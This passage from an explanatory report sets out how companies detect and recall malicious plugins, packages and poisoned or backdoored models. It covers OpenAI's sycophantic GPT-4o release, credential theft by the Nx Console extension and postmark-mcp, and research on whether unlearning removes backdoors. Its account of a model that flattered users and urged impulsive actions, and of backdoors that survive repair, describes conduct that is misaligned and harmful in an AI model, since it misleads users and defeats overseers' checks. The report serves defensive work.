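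For models, the best-documented cases involve accidental faults. In April 2025, OpenAI gave a new version of GPT-4o to a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the released model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions.

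The test group was probably large enough. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a test on 0.1% of them would have included 500,000 people. But OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Its conditions for release did not include a test for sycophancy, and it had no rule for what to do when expert testers were uneasy. It has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

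The last stage was also short. OpenAI began the full rollout on a Thursday and finished it on Friday, but the problem was not clear until Sunday. On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the old version, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, though it might have produced fewer complaints and so delayed the discovery.

Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the agent's system prompt, that limited the length of its answers. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April. To investigate users' complaints, it then removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

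An earlier fault in Claude Code behaved more like a backdoor, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. From then on, the program kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning. The change got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic fixed it 15 days after the release. Staff missed the fault partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get, and plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. A company should likewise test the exact file it will deploy, with the same settings.

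### What to watch

For code, the most useful signs are the files it opens and the connections it makes. The malicious Nx Console extension searched for cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the contents of 1Password, a password manager. Hsu reports that it sent what it found over ordinary encrypted web connections, through GitHub's interface, and hidden in DNS lookups, the requests that turn site names into addresses. A rule against unfamiliar addresses might have missed the traffic to GitHub, since programmers connect to it all day. The file access would have been easier to recognise as suspicious, because a tool for running builds has no reason to open a password manager.

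A company should also watch the accounts that a new tool could reach. A week before publishing the malicious extension, the attacker deleted records of automated runs from several Nx repositories. Nx's audit log recorded the deletions, but nobody was monitoring it. A company can also plant a false password that raises an alarm when someone tries it. This adds little work, because no legitimate program should ever use the password.

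For models, the company should send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the answers, because this makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the old version completes 80% of tasks correctly and the new one 77%. If each version received different tasks, the company would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If both versions received the same tasks, and one succeeded where the other failed on 10% of them, about 870 tasks would be enough.

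The comparison should cover harms as well as quality, for example by running a security checker on any code the two versions write. The comparison can't find a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the requests, so the backdoor tests described earlier are still needed.

For plugins, the company should record which function the agent used in each tool call, what data it sent and where. Someone can then compare the record with the list of permissions written at admission. A record kept only by the agent would have missed the theft in postmark-mcp, because the tool server added the extra recipient after the agent's request. The mail service's log would have shown it. During the trial, a tester should send a few known messages and check what left the company.

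### Recalling a package or plugin

Withdrawing a malicious package is usually the quickest part of a recall. The next table gives the Nx timings from Hsu's account, counted from when a maintainer received the marketplace's email.

| Step | Time after the email |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal from Microsoft's marketplace | 11 minutes |
| Withdrawal from Open VSX | 33 minutes |
| Public advisory and first messages to users | 4 h 25 min |
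| Start of work to replace credentials | 6 h 11 min |

Deleting the extension did not remove the separate backdoor it had installed, which on Macs started again after every reboot. Hsu advises victims to replace every credential the machine could reach and to consider rebuilding the machine completely. They should replace the credentials from a clean machine, or the malware may steal the new ones too.

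Credentials that the attacker doesn't seem to have used need replacing too. In December 2024 an attacker compromised the build process of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and published malicious versions of its Python package. Nesbitt notes that a later wave of malicious releases used an older PyPI upload token. Revoking that token after the first wave would have blocked those uploads.

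A recall notice has to identify the exact version. OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026) correctly names Nx Console 18.95.0 but dates its release to 19 May, a day later than Hsu does. A company that searched its records only for installations on 19 May could have missed infected machines, so searching by version number or file hash is safer.

### Copies that outlast their source

Recalling a model is harder because other people may have copied, compressed or modified it. The best figures are for "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the training that causes a model to refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. Deleting every original would therefore leave 70% of these repositories in place.

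The number of copies per original varies widely around this average. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Many copies also exist outside Hugging Face, especially on Ollama, which 43% of the applications in the study mentioned in their documentation.

The account Triangle104 had published 936 of the compressed copies. The account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data for its analysis. 10a Labs says copies still circulate elsewhere but doesn't count them, so the case shows that removal is incomplete but not how many copies remain. The other totals are also approximate, because a language model classified the repositories and no person checked its accuracy.

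People copy uncensored models because they want them, whereas most would presumably delete a poisoned model once they heard about the problem. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so whoever recalls a popular model should contact the largest redistributors directly, as well as asking the hub to remove the original.

Compression changes a file's hash, so searching for the original's hash won't find compressed copies. A description of each copy's origin would help, but 10a Labs couldn't identify the underlying base model for about 6% of the repositories it classified. A company therefore can't rely on the hub's records to work out which of its own models come from a poisoned one.

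### What a lineage record must hold

A lineage record lists what each artefact came from and what people made from it. For every model, dataset and plugin in use, the company should be able to look up:

- the file's hash, its exact source and version, and the date it arrived;
- the base model, datasets, adapters and other models that went into it, each with its own hash;
- the training code and settings, so that someone can repeat the work;
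- every fine-tuned, merged or compressed version made from it, and any training data it generated;
- the machines, services and customers that use it, including backups.

The records need to link each model file to its parent and each parent to the files made from it. Suppose a company fine-tuned one base model for five departments and compressed each result in three ways. If the base model proves malicious, the company has 21 model files to withdraw. If the records name only each file's immediate parent, someone can still find all 21, but only by tracing every chain by hand, and one missing entry hides every file below it.

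The record should also cover the work a model has done. If a backdoored model wrote insecure code for six months, replacing the model does not remove that code. The company needs to know which files the model wrote so that someone can check them again.

A company that buys a pretrained model can't compile a complete record of its training data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that users usually can't see what a model was trained on, so the data they ask a developer to remove may not match what the model learned. The company can keep exact records of its own fine-tuning, but it depends on the developer for records of the original training.

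### Retraining or unlearning

The surest repair is to train again without the poisoned material. How much that costs depends on where the poison entered.

| What proved malicious | Repair |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuning dataset | return to the saved base model and fine-tune it without that dataset |
| A base model's weights | choose another base model and repeat every fine-tuning run |
| A model that wrote training data | discard the data and retrain every model that used it |
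| Text in the original training data | replace the model, since few users could afford to retrain it |

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen examples by adjusting a trained model, using less computing than retraining it without them. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on a small image classifier and a 355-million-parameter language model. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None matched retraining across the different kinds of poison.

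Some results came close to those of retraining. One kind of poison reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, and continuing to train on clean data raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. The same method usually failed against poison designed to change the answer for particular inputs. In a simpler model, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that training on clean examples moved the weights almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison, which may explain why the poison can remain after more clean training.

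A company may not find every poisoned example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, even full retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods quickly get worse when fewer than 80% of such examples are known. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the company found 1,000 of them, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

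In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, however, one method removed a simple image backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples were known, by weakening the weights most closely tied to those examples. But Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the same method on image models, and it failed even when all the poisoned examples were known. The method in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* works backwards from a wrong answer. It alters the input that produced the answer, looks for training examples whose estimated influence drops sharply, and retrains the model without them. It worked against three kinds of attack on image models.

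If a company knows a backdoor's trigger, it can train the model to ignore it. An older method trains the model away from the attacker's chosen answer, but this can make the trigger produce a different wrong answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train the model to respond to each text in the same way with and without the trigger. They minimise

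loss = errors on clean text + λ₁ × change in predictions + λ₂ × change in activations + λ₃ × distance from the original weights

The two changes are those caused by adding the trigger, and the λs set each term's weight. The method reduced the trigger's effect more than earlier ones did. However, the tests used tasks with two to four possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so they don't show that the method would stop a model from writing insecure code. The method also needs the trigger, which a scanner like Microsoft's might not recover.

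Even a successful repair may not last. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model has unlearned something only if it is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Many studies check only that the model no longer gives a certain answer. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little more fine-tuning, or compression alone, brought "forgotten" material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found the same effect after fine-tuning on harmless data. These studies mostly concern facts and texts, so they don't prove that a removed backdoor would return, but they are relevant because companies fine-tune and compress models before using them. A company that relies on unlearning until it can retrain should repeat its tests on the final compressed file, using the known trigger and variations of it.
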